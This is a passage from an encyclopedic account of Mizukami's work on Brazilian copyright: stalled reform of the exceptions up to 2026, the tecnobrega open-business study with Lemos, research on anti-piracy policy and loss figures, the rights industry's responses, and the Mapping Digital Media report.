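The Ministry of Culture moved the part of its reform covering organisations that collect royalties into a separate bill, which Congress passed in 2013. The impeachment of President Dilma Rousseff in 2016 interrupted work on the rest, including the exceptions. An opinion article in Brasil de Fato still calls reform urgent and says students have trouble getting essential materials.

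By late 2026 Congress had not passed a general reform of the exceptions. On 5 November 2026 the lower house approved a narrow reform, according to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Deputados aprovam projeto que permite adaptar obras em Linguagem Simples*. The bill would let people adapt works non-commercially for readers with disabilities, especially intellectual disabilities, for example by rewriting them in plain language. It still needs the Senate's approval. The 2010 consultation draft had proposed an exception covering every disability that requires an adapted format.

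The Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 4968, de 2024* (2024) describes a separate bill to amend the copyright statute and does not list article 46, which contains the private copying rule, among the provisions that would change. The Senate has also passed a bill on artificial intelligence that includes an exception for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large collections of works. At a Senado Federal hearing on 3 August 2026, participants were still waiting for the lower house's rapporteur to present a report on the artificial intelligence bill. IAB's *Indicação 76/2026* (2026), an opinion from an institute of Brazilian lawyers, raises the possibility that the lower house will delete that bill's whole copyright section. Neither bill would restore the right to make a full private copy, which students lost in 1998.

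## Research on music, piracy and digital media in Brazil

While arguing for broader copyright exceptions, Mizukami also studied markets where copyright had little practical effect. He and Lemos wrote about tecnobrega in Belém, where most performers were happy for street vendors to sell copies of their songs. With a larger team, he then examined how the Brazilian government and the entertainment industry tried to stop vendors from selling unauthorised copies of other music and films. The prices and sales figures in both studies date from the 2000s, when these vendors mainly sold CDs and DVDs.

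### Tecnobrega and open business

In "From Free Software to Free Culture", their chapter in Shaver, Mizukami and Lemos asked how people can earn money from culture that anyone may copy. They took their model from software. The programmer Richard Stallman had promoted free software on moral grounds, arguing that users should be free to run, study, change and share their programs. In the late 1990s a breakaway group renamed it "open source" and recommended it to companies as technically superior and good for business. Since anyone could copy the programs, firms such as Red Hat earned money from customisation and technical support.

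Some musicians had tried a similar approach, which Mizukami and Lemos call open business. The American musician Saul Williams offered an album free or for five dollars, and 18.3 per cent of downloaders paid in the first few months. Radiohead let fans decide what to pay for a download, but the band was already famous, so its experience is a poor guide to what beginners can earn. Tecnobrega was a better test because new performers depended on free copying to become known.

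The figures come from a 2007 study by CTS, Instituto Overmundo and two research institutes, based on interviews and surveys in Belém. Brega, roughly "tacky", is a popular style with romantic lyrics. Record labels and radio stations dominated the local scene until about 2000. Musicians then began adding electronic sounds in cheap home studios, and labels, music publishers and royalty collecting societies had no part in the new style.

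A tecnobrega singer usually starts with a single song. The singer records it in a DJ's home studio, or alone, as 48 per cent of bands did. If the DJ likes the song, it goes on a compilation, which unauthorised reproducers copy in bulk and supply to street vendors. The singer receives no royalties, but a hit brings invitations to perform, and the singer puts together an album only after that. Because the discs often lack proper credits, singers work their names into the lyrics.

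The main payments were:

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Singer to studio DJ, to record a song | R$30 to about R$300 |
| Singer to a popular DJ, for a place on a compilation | Up to R$50 |
| Public to street vendor | R$3.54 per CD, R$4.17 per DVD on average |
| Band's fee for a concert | About R$2,200 |
| Audience to band, for discs at a concert | R$7.46 per CD, R$10 per DVD on average |
| Party planner to sound system | R$300 to R$10,000 |
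| Public to party planner, for a ticket | Usually R$10 to R$20 |

Street vendors in Belém sold an average of 286,208 tecnobrega CDs and 178,708 DVDs a month, worth about R$1.76 million. Bands sold an average of 77 CDs and 53 DVDs per concert, for about R$1,100. These sales made up about a third of the bands' takings, even though fans could buy music for less on the street.

The biggest events were parties built around *aparelhagens*, huge mobile sound systems with lights, video and star DJs. The state of Pará had more than four thousand tecnobrega parties a month. A large party cost its planner about R$22,000. If 3,000 people paid R$10 each, the planner made R$8,000 plus the profit on drinks, but could lose money if few people came.

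Mizukami and Lemos call the business lucrative, but their figures do not show that many musicians made a living from it. Most parties had only DJs playing recordings, so the musicians got publicity but no fee. Mizukami and Lemos report the average payment for a concert but not how many concerts a band played. Even among the owners of sound systems, who were central to the scene, only 10 per cent made their whole living from the work.

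### The social commons

Mizukami and Lemos describe tecnobrega as a social commons, a term Lemos had introduced for works that people share because copyright is unfamiliar, irrelevant or impossible to enforce where they live. In a legal commons, by contrast, authors license their works for sharing. Mizukami and Lemos also found social commons in rich countries, such as the mixtape markets of New York and London.

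They conclude that a mature music industry can develop without copyright protection. Tecnobrega is good evidence for this, but the result may not apply to other kinds of work. A song costs little to record and can lead to paid concerts, while a textbook or a feature film costs far more to produce and has no obvious equivalent of a concert. The reproducers also copied mainstream music, so piracy probably helped pay for the network that distributed tecnobrega.

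Mizukami and Lemos argue that these reproducers were not pirates when they copied tecnobrega, because the musicians had tacitly agreed to it. However, while 66 per cent of artists in the survey encouraged vendors to sell their work, 34 per cent discouraged it. As they became successful, some bands began to condemn piracy of their albums but still used vendors to promote individual songs.

A tacit agreement was also legally risky. Article 29 of Law 9.610/98 requires the rightsholder's "previous and express authorization", so a singer who fell out with a vendor could sue, with an unpredictable result. Informality also limited growth. Few sound-system owners had formed companies, so they found it harder to raise money and depended on party planners. Mizukami and Lemos therefore did not regard informality as an ideal and wanted to bring tecnobrega within the law, perhaps through Creative Commons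 licences.

They warned that two kinds of optimism would lead supporters of open culture to stop pressing for legal reform. Supporters might see culture flourishing despite bad laws and assume the laws no longer matter. Or they might think well-written licences are enough, although a hostile legislature or court can make them much less useful.

Creative Commons already had opponents in the Brazilian music business. Fernando Brant, a composer and president of the Brazilian Union of Composers, attacked its licences in articles in 2006 and 2007. In the title of the first, he called them an irrevocable renunciation of the author's right. According to Mizukami and Lemos, Brant and other critics claimed that the licences harmed authors, benefited a few large companies such as Google and Microsoft, and would lead to "barbarism".

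Mizukami and Lemos did not answer the criticisms one by one, but replied that this was misinformation and could do real damage because most Brazilians knew little about copyright. Brant was right that the licences are irrevocable, since an author cannot withdraw permission from people who already have it, but the author does not renounce copyright. Shaver and her contributors, for example, kept the copyright in their book and let anyone copy it for non-commercial purposes with credit. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, because collecting societies depend on royalties and CTS was Creative Commons's partner in Brazil.

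### How Brazil made its policy on piracy

Mizukami's next large project was about copyright enforcement. He wrote the Brazilian chapter of Karaganis's *Media Piracy in Emerging Economies* (2011) with Oona Castro, Luiz Fernando Moncau and Lemos. Instituto Overmundo had described the research and quoted a draft of the chapter in its August 2010 report.

The team wanted to know who made Brazil's anti-piracy policy, who paid for it and who benefited. Over six months, researchers interviewed more than twenty people, including officials, industry representatives and a member of Congress. They observed a police unit for intellectual property crimes, compared prices in shops, online and at Rio's Uruguaiana street market, and analysed hundreds of news articles.

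Mizukami and his colleagues traced the policy largely to American trade pressure. In 2000 the International Intellectual Property Alliance (IIPA), the industry group that also complained about photocopying, asked the US government to review Brazil's trade privileges under a program that lowers American tariffs on some goods from developing countries. The United States opened a review in 2001 and put Brazil on its Priority Watch List for intellectual property in 2002. The researchers thought Brazilian officials worried less about the list than about losing trade with the United States, then Brazil's largest trading partner.

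Brazil created an interministerial committee on piracy in 2002, but industry groups soon doubted that it was effective. A congressional inquiry in 2003 and 2004 recommended a new body, and the government set up the National Council to Combat Piracy (CNCP) in the Ministry of Justice. Industry groups sat on the council alongside government ministries, which gave them direct access to policymakers.

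IIPA's *2006 Special 301* (2006) supports this account of American influence. It lists steps that US government sources supplied in connection with the trade review, which ended in January 2006. These included more raids on well-known markets, action on the Paraguayan border, tougher criminal penalties and completion of the 99 items in the CNCP's own national plan.

WIPO's *Country Focus* gives a favourable account of the plan. Tighter controls at crossings such as the bridge between Brazil and Paraguay led to the seizure of 33 million illegal CDs and other goods. This figure measures enforcement, but does not show whether pirated music became harder to buy.

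The CNCP divided its work into repressive, economic and educational measures. Its members disagreed about the economic ones. Companies wanted lower taxes, while the government wanted new business models and access to profit data from companies that complained of losses. Members agreed more easily on educational measures because these put the blame on consumers. Companies paid for most of the educational campaigns, with the government's approval, and Mizukami and his colleagues considered the campaigns industry advocacy.

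### Testing the loss figures

Brazilian newspapers often reported how much piracy cost companies and the state. Most of the data came from industry associations, the US trade representative and the CNCP. The team examined the studies behind such claims, starting with IIPA's reports because they combine figures from several industries and influence American trade policy.

For each study, the researchers asked who had paid for it and whether its methods and questionnaire were public. They checked whether the method suited the question and whether the wording was biased. They then compared the results with the press releases to check for exaggerated claims.

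Some organisations did not release their methods or questionnaires, and others released only parts of them. The team concluded that anti-piracy campaigns had no credible empirical support. This is a fair criticism of the published evidence, but it does not prove that the losses were small.

The main difficulty is working out how many legal sales piracy replaces. Suppose vendors sell 1,000 pirated copies of a film whose legal DVD costs R$40. The lost sales come to R$40,000 if every buyer would otherwise have bought the legal disc, but only R$4,000 if one in ten would have. The team found no reliable way to measure this effect.

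It also failed to establish what enforcement cost. Police budgets had no separate line for piracy, and company representatives either did not know what their employers spent or could not disclose it. Many interviewees thought private spending was higher than public spending. The researchers therefore could not compare in money the "Costs and Benefits" named in the project's title.

### Prices and policing

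Mizukami and his colleagues attributed piracy to poor distribution, new technology and changing consumer habits as well as prices. Piracy led companies not to release some games and consoles in Brazil, so people there had no legal way to buy them.

They argued that Brazil relied too heavily on criminal law to enforce copyright. Police had to investigate every case of commercial infringement, and public prosecutors had to pursue it unless they could persuade a judge to shelve it for lack of evidence. Time spent on street vendors left less for other crimes, and more convictions would further strain prisons. The researchers wanted Brazil to interpret its treaty obligations in ways that minimized the use of criminal law.

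They doubted the common claim that organised crime ran street piracy because it offered high profits at low risk. Vendors faced a lot of competition from each other and from free downloads, so profits may not have been high. The team treated this as a question for further research.

Karaganis's *Media Piracy in Emerging Economies* as a whole reaches firmer conclusions than the Brazilian team's 2010 report, which said only that there was no evidence that enforcement was effective enough to stop piracy. Some thirty-five researchers spent three years studying Brazil, India, Russia, South Africa, Mexico and Bolivia. They found no systematic link between media piracy and organised crime in any of these countries, and no effect of a decade of stricter enforcement on the overall supply of pirated goods.

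The whole volume also puts more emphasis on prices. Relative to local incomes, a CD, a DVD or a copy of Microsoft Office cost five to ten times as much in Brazil, Russia or South Africa as in the United States or Europe. Karaganis and his colleagues found that prices were lower where strong domestic companies competed for local customers. The Brazilian chapter could not have established this alone, because the finding depends on comparing countries.

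### The rights industry's position

The industry group IIPA (2019) argued that companies will not keep investing in creative work and artists unless governments respect and enforce copyright. It criticised Brazil's previous administration for tolerating infringing online services and doubting the value of enforcement, and welcomed the CNCP's revival under the new one.

IIPA (2017) asked for more prosecutions of major online pirates, with strong penalties to deter others, but it also complained that taxes and duties on imported games and consoles were holding back the legal market. Mizukami's team likewise thought that poor access to legal goods encouraged piracy. The two sides disagreed mainly about who should improve access. IIPA wanted the government to lower taxes, while the researchers also wanted companies to reconsider their business models.

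IIPA can also respond to the finding that enforcement failed by arguing that Brazil never funded enough of it. IIPA (2010) praised the CNCP's new national plan, but IIPA (2011) asked for more resources to carry it out, and IIPA (2023) made a similar request for a later plan. This argument is hard to test without knowing what a better-funded council would have achieved. Still, after so many years, IIPA needs better evidence that more money would make enforcement work.

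The industry's requests have changed with the technology. IIPA's *2024 Special 301 Report on Copyright Protection and Enforcement* (2024) recommended keeping Brazil on the Watch List, the less serious of the two American lists. IIPA (2026) wants the telecommunications regulator, ANATEL, to keep blocking pirate services and stop imports of piracy devices. It also wants the film agency, ANCINE, to act against illegal transmissions, and state courts to assign copyright cases to specialised judges. Blocking a streaming service is very different from raiding a market stall, so the 2010 and 2011 studies cannot show whether blocking works.

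Some industry research now focuses on the risks of piracy to users. The Alliance for Creativity and Entertainment's *Consumer Risk from Piracy in Brazil* (2026) reports elevated risks in every category of pirate service it examined, and the highest in peer-to-peer file sharing. It also warns that many streaming devices from China arrive with insecure or infected software. These risks could be real even if piracy cost the industry nothing. They are a reason to warn consumers and inspect devices, but they do not rule out high prices as one reason people turned to pirate services.

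### Mapping Digital Media

Missing data was also a problem in *Mapping Digital Media: Brazil* (2013), which took Mizukami, Jhessica Reia and Joana Varon nearly four years. They looked beyond copyright to media ownership, internet access and regulation. Ownership is a constitutional as well as an economic issue in Brazil, because article 220 of the 1988 Constitution forbids media monopolies and oligopolies.

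The piracy researchers had earlier been unable to count jobs in Brazil's culture or software industries because the official employment databases were not open enough, and they had no reliable data on some newer kinds of cultural production. The 2013 report describes Brazilian internet regulation as it stood a year before the Marco Civil.
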